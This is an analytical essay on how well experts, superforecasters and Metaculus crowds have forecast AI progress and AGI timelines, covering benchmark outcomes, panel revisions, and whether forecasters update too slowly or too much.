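The institute compared its forecasters with two simple rules. A no-change rule predicts that a $10 cost will stay at $10 and that an event that has never happened will still not happen. A trend rule continues the current rate of change, so it predicts that a $10 cost that has been falling by $1 a year will be $8 in two years. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, though they did far better than a sample of the educated public.

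The individual forecasters lost to the trend rule, which gives recent trends full weight, partly because their forecasts were noisy. Taking the median of many forecasts removes much of the noise, and it improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule but no sign that they beat the trend rule, so noise may not explain all of the individuals' failure. Taken alone, the loss to the trend rule looks like the opposite of extrapolation bias, because people who rely too heavily on recent trends should lose to a rule that gives trends less weight.

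The mix of questions helped both rules. Many were about rare events, such as attacks with nuclear or biological weapons, that did not occur. A forecaster who gives such an event a 3% chance may be right and still score slightly worse than a rule that gives it no chance. Other questions were about quantities that change slowly and steadily, where a trend is hard to beat over two or three years. A trend rule that wins in 2024 may do badly in 2040, as with Farmer and Lafond's cost data.

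The result probably does not hold for the AI questions alone. The no-change rule must have failed on them, because AI improved so much. In mid-2022 it would have given a forecast of 50% on MATH for 2024, some 40 points too low. The trend rule's performance depends on when the trend begins and ends. At the pace Steinhardt calculated, which includes Minerva's score, MATH would have reached 100% before the end of 2023. A forecast of 100% for mid-2024 would have been 10 points too high, an error as large as that of the AI experts' median forecast of 80%, which was too low. A forecaster who applied the trend rule a week before Minerva appeared would have predicted almost no progress.

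In 2022, the Olympiad had no steady series of scores to extend, so any rule that waited for a clear trend would have missed the gold medal, as nearly everyone did. A trend rule might have beaten the superforecasters on some AI benchmarks, but it would not have reliably avoided their mistakes.

### Too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture

The tournament's climate questions contradict the simple explanation that the AI results reflect careful forecasters' distrust of bold claims about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups expected machines to capture 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, respectively, directly from the air. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too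 high. Unless capture had shrunk since 2022, a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

The experts in each field expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Expertise in a subject may go along with optimism about it, justified or not. A tendency to expect moderate progress everywhere would explain both groups' errors better than general caution, because it would lead forecasters to underestimate technologies that advance quickly and overestimate those that stall. This is only a plausible reading, though, since it rests on two climate technologies and four AI results, and the energy experts whom Meng and co-authors studied had made the opposite error.

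In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved. Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers, but showed no bias in either direction across all the questions together. When the forecasts were too high, they were often much too high, with the outcome more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted range than anywhere else below the median.

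Some of these questions had little to do with AI capabilities. One of the computing questions was about the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Still, Prieto's results make it harder to describe the benchmark errors as a general failure to appreciate fast technological change. In the same results, forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead, although a comparison over such a short range can't show how accuracy changes ten years ahead.

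One forecast from the 2022 tournament extends further, to the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030. Superforecasters and experts both gave medians of roughly $100 million to $180 million, as Planned Obsolescence reported. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the tournament's forecasts implied that spending would grow by about 6% to 20% a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used a range of 34% to 91% based on past growth. At Epoch's rates, spending that started at $60 million would reach between about $620 million and $11 billion after eight years. The forecasters evidently gave the recent trend very little weight, although the economic evidence would lead one to expect them to give it too much when forecasting eight years ahead.

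This question has not yet resolved, and it concerns money rather than capability. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Forecasting somewhat below the trend was reasonable, because training costs can't keep doubling every year or two forever, but the example still shows that long-range AI forecasters do not always extrapolate.

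### From short-range accuracy to long-range views

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) summarizes the teams' arguments about extrapolation. Participants who expected advanced AI soon pointed to impressive recent progress. Others replied that this relied too much on the recent past and too little on the longer view. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. Advanced AI meant a single system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners and answer expert questions in many fields.

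AI then progressed faster than most of the second group expected, but a forecaster can guess too low on a score for 2024 and still be right that one fast year is weak evidence about 2060. Scores two years ahead depend mostly on methods that already exist, while the date of advanced AI also depends on obstacles that nobody has met yet. The forecasts that can be checked so far reached only one to three years ahead, mostly short of the range where economic forecasters revise too much.

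The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views about existential risks by 2100. The comparison covered risks rather than arrival dates and included questions on climate and weapons, so skill at forecasting AI benchmarks in particular might still be informative. Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, so there is little data to test this.

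The long-range answers were also unstable and, as in the AI Impacts surveys, seem to have depended on the wording of the question. After the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave at least an even chance of AGI by 2070. The question this time defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same degree. In the same questionnaire, about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years (by 2072).

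More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has, both groups' forecasts will have been too low, the superforecasters' by much more. Otherwise, the result will barely distinguish between the groups, since both thought it very likely.

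## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 and 2026

The 2022 tournament recorded its participants' beliefs over a few months, so it shows little about how those beliefs changed in later years. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of the same people. Members forecast some outcomes that are months away and others that are decades away, and the institute repeats some questions to see how each person's answers change. This is the closest anyone has come to running the economists' test on AI forecasts, because AI Impacts surveys different researchers each time and the benchmark contests looked only a few years ahead. Sarma and colleagues think questioning one group repeatedly may help separate real changes of opinion from noise.

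### Members, schedule and scoring

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff of the leading AI companies.

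The institute plans to run the surveys for at least three years, and each survey has five or six questions. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, members usually give a median and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome, often for several dates. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters earn $1,000. Accurate forecasters can also win prizes, and the scoring rules reward people most, on average, for stating what they believe. Members work alone, unlike the teams in the 2022 tournament, so a persuasive colleague can't sway many forecasts at once.

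The experts who replied differed somewhat from those the institute invited. About 28% of those who replied had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at top AI companies, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed.

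Revisions are also harder to study when members leave the panel. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, then by another 4% in the third. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute's report on the second round, counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute can still measure revisions correctly by comparing only people who answered in both of the rounds being compared, but those who stay may follow AI news more closely than those who leave.

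### Near forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He had joined the panel in August 2025, so he was also scoring his own answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has commented on some of the same results in its posts about individual surveys, including *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on the survey of late 2025, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on the survey of April and May 2026.

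| Measure | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% METR time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, depending on the group | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
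| Share of work assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best model had solved 19% of them by April 2025, and the institute showed members this figure before they answered. Members were forecasting the highest score ever reached, which can't fall, so the experts' forecast for 2030 is already certain to be too low. The public's median forecast was even lower, at 50%. Todd's forecast for 2030 was 97%, which AI had nearly reached more than four years early.

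The result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, is less dramatic than it looks in percentages, because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts' median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The forecast was too low on either score, by about three problems or about six.

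Members may have underestimated AI use at work partly because the institute gave them a starting figure that was too low. It told them that AI assisted about 2% of American work hours in late 2024, but a later revision raised that figure to about 4.1%. A member who expected use to double in a year would have answered 4%. If Todd's 5.7% comes from the same series, use grew by only about 40% from the revised figure, so members may even have overestimated growth.

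The table also makes the panel's record look worse than it is, because forecasts for 2030 that were too high can't be proven wrong yet. For example, it is too early to score the experts' median forecast that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from about 0.3% in late 2024. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

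Even so, the benchmark forecasts missed in the same direction in three surveys over about nine months. Todd found that, across all the forecasts he looked at, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Of his own five formal forecasts on the panel, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low.

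Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. He often placed his forecasts halfway between a faster recent trend and a slower, older one, a choice that matters again for METR's time horizon. He also thought about scores in points instead of proportions. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, adding the same number of points gives 6% next, while doubling again gives 8%.

The best FrontierMath score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40% at the end of the year. Adding another 21 points would have given 61% by September 2026, and repeating the proportional rise would have given 84%. The actual score was 94%. A forecast that is far too low therefore doesn't always mean the forecaster ignored the trend, because they may have relied entirely on recent progress and extended it as a straight line.

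### A slowdown after 2026

In the survey of April and May 2026, members forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026, and the year in which the longest measured horizon would reach eight hours. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The last two columns of the table show how fast it would have to double to match each group's median near-term and long-term forecasts.

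| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time until the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7–8 years |

All three groups expected the time horizon to double in seven or eight months and then grow much more slowly. This is the opposite of extrapolation bias, in which forecasters give recent progress too much weight and expect the fast pace to continue. With a doubling every seven months, the experts' 3.4 hours would have become eight hours by the autumn of 2027.

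The slow growth after 2026 may partly be due to members answering the two questions without comparing them. People can also answer differently when asked for a year than when asked for a quantity, but in the AI Impacts surveys the respondents who named years gave earlier dates. That effect would make the slowdown here look smaller. The near-term forecasts soon looked low too. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came within 18 minutes of the experts' median.

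### The repeated question about 2040

The same survey repeated a question for the first time. In the summer of 2025, the panel had forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as the printing press. Level 10 is a change as large as the rise of humans. Members divided 100% probability among the levels, and the institute calculated each member's average level.

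| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison includes 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about nine months apart. Among all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

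These changes are larger than they look, because each step from decade to century to millennium stands for something ten times as rare. If members thought AI would reach level 9 with fast progress and level 7.5 with slow progress, a rise of 0.20 would mean they had raised the chance of fast progress by 13 percentage points. A rise of 0.39 would mean 26 points, which would be a large change of mind in nine months.

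Experts' average probability that AI would be at least a technology of the century rose from 63% to 70%, but their average probability of the most extreme outcomes, level 9 or higher, rose only from 32% to 35%. These averages include everyone who answered each survey, so small changes in membership may affect them. Among the experts who answered both surveys, the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

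Oddly, 11% moved down by more than a level while AI kept beating the panel's benchmark forecasts. Some may have concluded that businesses were slow to adopt AI. Others probably had no precise view and would have given a different answer a week later, so the group averages are a better guide than individual revisions.

### AGI dates

In the 2026 survey, the institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human work.

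Members first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming that it happens before 2100. On that assumption, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of its happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

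Because the dates are conditional, they are earlier than the experts' overall forecast implies. Combining the experts' medians gives a 40% chance (half of 80%) that most of the panel will agree by 2050, and a 60% chance (three-quarters of 80%) by 2065. The overall forecast therefore reaches even odds in the late 2050s, but this is a rough estimate because the medians come from two separate answers.

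On the other hand, AGI might exist for some time before most panellists accept that it does, so they may expect the technology to arrive earlier than their answers suggest. The institute has published no AGI forecast from the panel's first year, so it is unclear whether members have revised their dates. Comparing these dates with the tournament's 2060 and 2046 would not measure a revision either, because the forecasters and definitions differ.

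### Forecasting what other members will say

An earlier question caused a dispute. In the summer of 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each description best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

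Critics objected that a forecast of how the panel will vote is not a probability of the outcome. Two members can give nearly the same answer while holding different beliefs. Suppose one member thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, so her average forecast is 24%. Another member is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of his colleagues to call it rapid, so he answers 25%.

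The institute asked in this way because people in 2030 may disagree about which description fits best, whereas a vote produces a number the institute can use to score forecasts and award prizes. But many members may have missed the distinction, and at least one superforecaster admitted missing it. The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress.

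Critics also complained that even the slow description included a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day, and members who expected less had no lower option. The institute agreed to make clear that the answers were about which of the three descriptions would match best, not the chance that everything in one of them would come true.

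In a separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked directly for the probability of each scenario. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. The average expert on the panel had expected 72% of the votes to go to those two scenarios. The respondents were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a revision of the panel's forecast.

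### Was the revision too small?

Answers to the panel's first repeated question don't show the large swings that over-revision would produce. That doesn't show that members revised correctly, because they may have revised too little, or the question may have been a poor measure of what they had learned.

Caution about 2040 is reasonable because AI's effect on society depends on how fast people adopt it as well as on what it can do. Karger and colleagues found that economists expected GDP growth of only 3.5% a year even if progress was rapid, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical work. Experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views on how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. A panel member could therefore move a forecast of AI capabilities several years earlier and hardly change the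 expected impact.

The same defence doesn't work for the capability forecasts. By April 2026 the institute had already written publicly that experts were underestimating progress on benchmarks, yet members still gave medians for METR's time horizon that a new model almost matched within three weeks. Forecasters who keep missing in one direction are probably correcting their expectations too slowly. But the benchmarks differed from survey to survey, so nobody can calculate a coefficient on revisions from these misses. Much of the underestimation may also be a level error that was there from the start.

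Members' reasons for their mathematics forecasts suggest how they went wrong. In the second survey, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Members with low forecasts often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those with high forecasts mostly ignored this record and relied on recent results, such as AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. In this case, the members who gave more weight to recent progress did better.

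The rules of the prize also lowered some forecasts. They require at least two years between publication and an award, and several members thought this ruled out 2027 almost regardless of what AI could do. These members were partly forecasting how the institute would judge the question. But Todd, who gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, says he missed because he hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast and had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

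A question's design can also make forecasters look too bold. In early 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected AI to beat their own group's past results on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many superforecasters thought the test favoured AI, so their early date partly reflected its design. The test compares new AI systems with human results from 2024, includes many questions on weather, sport and finance, and gives AI repeated chances to win. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this reading, but the panel members' written reasons support it.

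The evidence suggests that members revised their answers to the capability questions too little rather than too much. The 2040 question is harder to interpret because nobody knows how much the news of those nine months should have changed expectations of AI's impact. The institute can learn more by asking the same members again and seeing whether their answers keep rising or fall partway back.

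## Crowd forecasts and prediction markets after major AI releases

The panel has repeated only one question so far, and only once. Metaculus has kept two questions about AGI open since 2020. Its users can change their forecasts on any day, so the questions provide a long record of how a crowd responds to AI news.

The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by the user Anthony (2020), opened in January 2020. A companion question asks about the first "general" AI system. Each question requires a single system to complete four tasks. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* reproduces both lists of tasks.

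| Kind of task | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
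| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students in mathematics on the SAT, an American college entrance exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using a robot |

Neither list matches the usual idea of AGI very well. The general question requires a dexterous robot, which most definitions leave out, but it doesn't require an AI that can hold a job.

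A credible statement by the developers can settle the weak question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote, according to the rules as copied by Our World in Data (2023). Forecasters are partly predicting what these three people will decide. The answer is the date when someone first described the system in public, which can be well before the vote. Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026.

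### The rise of 2021 and the fall of 2022

Metaculus forecasters first moved their dates later. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, a post from April 2022, noted that the median had been 2032 in August 2020 and had risen as high as 2047 by October 2021. The commenters were probably discussing the weak question, since another described its four tasks as almost solved. The same commenter wondered whether the dates had risen because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, and had then fallen because Google's new language model, PaLM, seemed equivalent to it.

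Forecasts on the general question followed a similar path. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, written ten days after the release of GPT-4, Chris_Leong (2023) reported medians a little over two years away for the weak question and about ten years for the general one. A commenter, gwern, wrote that dates on the general question had drifted later all through 2021 and then dropped "like a stone". He found the drift puzzling because, in his view, research that year had strongly supported the idea that larger models keep getting better. He also couldn't find a release that explained a turn in December 2021. The obvious candidates, such as PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2, came out some months later.

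Another commenter, dsj, thought the data were too noisy to show in which month the turn came. He suggested that the crowd had revised its forecast steeply once, in early 2022, and had changed it little since. If he was right, most of the fall came before ChatGPT, and the crowd revised its dates before the AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys began to revise theirs.

### Extrapolating the forecast itself

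A reader of Chris_Leong's post, Gabe M, fitted a straight line to the general question's past forecasts. The predicted date had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that continued, the predicted date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. His first fit, before he downloaded the data again, had given a slope of 6.5 years and a date about four months earlier.

After gwern pointed out that the forecasts formed an inverted V, Gabe M repeated the extrapolation using only those from 2022 onward. On the new, steeper line, the predicted date moved 16 years earlier each year and would match the current date on October 31, 2023.

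Both dates passed without the question resolving. At the end of October 2025, three weeks after the later date, the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033, about the same as in March 2023.

The line through all the data fitted badly from the start. Its slope and end point imply a forecast of about 2040 for March 2023, when the crowd's actual median was around 2033. The line fitted from 2022 onward passes through about 2053 at the start of 2022 and 2033 in March 2023. It described the recent past much better but produced the worse prediction. Farmer and Lafond's cost data showed the same danger in fitting a trend to a short window, although their trend was in technology and this one is in opinions.

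Gabe M said these dates would follow if the crowd kept revising in the same way, and he seemed surprised by them. A crowd that expected to keep revising at that pace would have moved its median to 2025 at once.

### Reasoning models, GPT-5 and the swings of 2026

In late 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows the medians around these and later releases, some taken directly from Metaculus and others quoted by Chris_Leong, 80,000 Hours (2026) and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

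| Date of forecast | Recent release | Median, weak question | Median, general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| Around New Year 2025 | o3 | 11 December 2026 | July 2031 |
| 18 July 2025 | – | 2 May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| End of October 2025 | – | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | November 2033 |
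| 15 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | – | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The crowd's forecast dates fell sharply in 2022 and stayed down, with the general median earlier than 2035 in every later figure. If the crowd had badly over-revised in 2022, its dates should have moved much of the way back, but they haven't.

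Smaller shifts in the forecasts have mostly reversed. The crowd's expected date for general AI moved about two years earlier between GPT-4's release and the start of 2025, then moved all the way back during 2025. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons for the reversal. Training on mathematics and code had not made the models much better at messier work, such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them more computing time per problem, and companies did not have enough chips to increase that time a hundredfold again. These were arguments that recent progress would not continue, so any error in the 2025 revision did not come from simple extrapolation.

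Measured progress did not slow down. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that GPT-5 was on trend, although the public saw it as a flop. Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. Together with Todd's finding that most forecasts since early 2025 underestimated progress, this suggests that the crowd moved its dates in the wrong direction in 2025.

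In February 2026, 80,000 Hours judged that opinion had probably overshot toward calm the previous autumn and was now overshooting toward urgency. The first judgment has held up better. The general median forecast date moved five months later between March and June, but by the second half of the year it was more than two years earlier than in June. Wiblin, who presented the original explanation of the 2025 pessimism, has since said it "might just be the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

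The crowd also seems to respond with a delay. Metaculus's weak median moved only 13 days between the 18 July forecast, made before GPT-5, and the forecast six weeks later, when GPT-5 had been out for over three weeks. By the end of October, it had shifted six months further into the future. Wiblin calls Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the key breakthrough behind the new optimism, yet the general median was later in January than before that release. Sorting AI releases by the Metaculus moves around them, as the study of bond yields in the next section does, could therefore miss some of the reaction.

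In March 2023, the crowd's median forecast for the weak question was mid-2025, which has proved too early, at least under the formal criteria. If the median was 2047 in October 2021, it had fallen by about 22 years. Suppose the question eventually resolves in September 2027. A fall of about 20 years would then have been right, so about a tenth of the revision was excessive. That error of about two years is small next to the error of about 20 years in the 2047 forecast.

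### When a steady drift is rational

Many people see a steady drift in a forecast as a mistake in itself. The idea behind this is the martingale property. If a forecaster uses her information well, her probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance:

probability today = expected probability tomorrow

A forecaster who expects her forecast to be higher tomorrow, on average, already has reason to raise it today. But this applies only to the average change, and the most likely change can still be in a predictable direction.

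Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a company will announce a certain breakthrough by the end of next year. She thinks there is a 10% chance of encouraging news this month, which would raise her forecast to 29%. Without such news, she will lower it to 19% because less time remains. Her current forecast equals the average of her possible future forecasts, as it should (0.1 × 29% + 0.9 × 19% = 20%), but it has a 90% chance of falling this month. An observer who saw it fall month after month might think she was updating too slowly, but if she dropped straight to 10%, her forecast would be too low.

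The same thing happens without a deadline. A forecaster who is 70% sure of something expects most new evidence to support it. She might have a two-thirds chance of moving up to 75% and a one-third chance of dropping to 60%, which again averages 70%. Her confidence will usually rise in small steps and sometimes fall in a larger one.

Drift is still some evidence that forecasters are slow to update, because slow forecasters drift more often than good ones. But it takes many resolved questions to tell the two groups apart.

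#### Why median dates break the rule

A median date doesn't have to follow the martingale rule. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives in 2060, and expects to learn which within a year. Her median is 2060. Next year it has a 40% chance of being 2030 and a 60% chance of being 2060, which averages 2048. She therefore expects her median to move twelve years earlier on average, yet she has no reason to change it now. Her mean date does follow the rule, because it is already 2048.

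Medians can also drift later for good reason. If an event has a 29% chance of happening in any year, the odds are even that it happens within two years. If a year passes without it, the odds are still even that it happens within the next two years, so the median date has moved a year later.

The weak question closely fits this pattern. For more than three years, the crowd expected weakly general AI in about two years. The median was a little over two years away in March 2023, and it was still 20 to 24 months away on each of the five dates in the table from December 2024 to June 2026. Earlier AI predictions similarly clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. A constant wait could be rational here if there were a fixed yearly chance that someone would get one system to do all four tasks. But AI improved enormously in those years, which should have raised that chance, unless the main obstacle was that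 developers had little reason to make a chatbot play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The expected wait shrank to little more than a year in the second half of 2026.

#### A better test of the swings

The chance that an event happens before a fixed date does obey the martingale rule. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, show that it also has a limited amount of movement to use up. If the forecast starts at a probability *p*, the squares of all its later changes should add up, on average, to

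*p* × (1 − *p*)

If a forecast starts at 50%, the squared changes in its probability should add up to 0.25, on average, by the time the answer is known. If the average across many such forecasts is higher, the forecaster is over-reacting to news or adding noise.

At the end of October 2025, the crowd gave a 50% chance of general AI before June 2033. By the second half of 2026, that chance had risen to about 61%, based on interpolation between the median and upper quartile shown on Metaculus. The square of this change is about 0.012, or a twentieth of the total. The change in probability was therefore modest, though the swing looks large in years. Smaller movements in between would add to the 0.012, but the medians suggest not by much.

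The 2022 drop in the crowd's dates may have been very different. If it raised the chance of general AI by 2033 from 15% to 50%, that one revision contributed about 0.12 of the 0.13 that a forecast starting at 15% should accumulate in its lifetime. Foster and Stine's total is an average over many forecasts, so a single sound forecast can exceed it. Still, a revision that large means that either the news was extraordinary or the earlier forecast was poor. A poor forecast is more likely, given how the crowd's dates had risen in 2021.

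### Does the crowd update too slowly?

Across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecast that had just risen was more likely to fall. If users were slow to react to news, rises would tend to follow rises. The reversals are probably due to noise, since on a question with few forecasters, one careless entry moves the median and the next person moves it back.

The busiest questions showed a little momentum. The correlation between one day's change and the next was perhaps 0.1, so a one-point rise was followed on average by a further rise of about a tenth of a point. This is weak evidence that forecasts update slowly. It is based on daily changes on questions of all kinds, so it can't rule out a delay of several months in forecasts of AGI.

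The practical dispute is about the advice to "update all the way", meaning that a forecaster who can see she will have to revise her forecast further should make the full revision now. An anonymous commenter on Chris_Leong's post had often heard this advice used to criticize the revisions of 2023. According to the critics, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 should have surprised nobody, because well-informed people had expected such systems for three years. The commenter replied that most forecasters had no access to those systems, and that to outsiders, excited reports about language models sounded much like the earlier ones about IBM's Watson, which had disappointed. Outsiders could tell the difference only by using the new models, the commenter argued, so for them the news was a few months old.

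That is a fair defence of the crowd's timing. The advice is logically hard to fault but difficult to follow, because a forecaster has to know where "all the way" is. In March 2023, a forecaster who extrapolated the crowd's recent movement would have forecast AGI for 2023 or 2025. In late 2025, the same approach would have pushed the date further into the 2030s shortly before the crowd's forecast moved earlier.

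FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) covers the same forecasters as the visualization on LessWrong. At the end, its author writes that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of his own next revision, but that he feels he can. If the feeling is justified, he should revise his forecast immediately. However, extrapolation bias would also produce this feeling after a run of impressive releases.

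### Accuracy on AI questions that have resolved

An analysis from July 2021 found weak evidence that Metaculus users had overestimated AI progress rather than underestimated it. It is described in Prieto's study of the forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Of the 64 resolved questions analyzed, 41 asked whether some development would occur by a given date. The crowd's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 of these developments would occur in time, but only 11 did. If those probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of so few successes would be about 2.5%. The questions were not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

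Some of these forecasts failed because nobody had tried to beat a certain record, or because a team had met the technical standard but had not submitted a paper to a journal, which the question required. Half of the yes-or-no questions resolved in 77 days or less, so they give little indication of how well the same people would forecast AGI.

In the 2021 analysis, the crowd did not consistently overestimate or underestimate AI progress on numerical questions. Of the 16 outcomes, eight showed more progress than forecast and eight showed less. But the crowd was overconfident, since 14 outcomes fell outside the range it had given a 50% chance, when about half should have.

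Later studies found that Metaculus forecasts are less accurate on AI than on other subjects. A March 2023 analysis cited by Prieto found this for yes-or-no questions, and also found lower accuracy on AI questions where forecasters had made more revisions. Forecasters might have revised too much, though harder questions probably attract more revisions anyway. Metaculus responded with a study of all 152 resolved AI questions, which found that the forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than the site's average.

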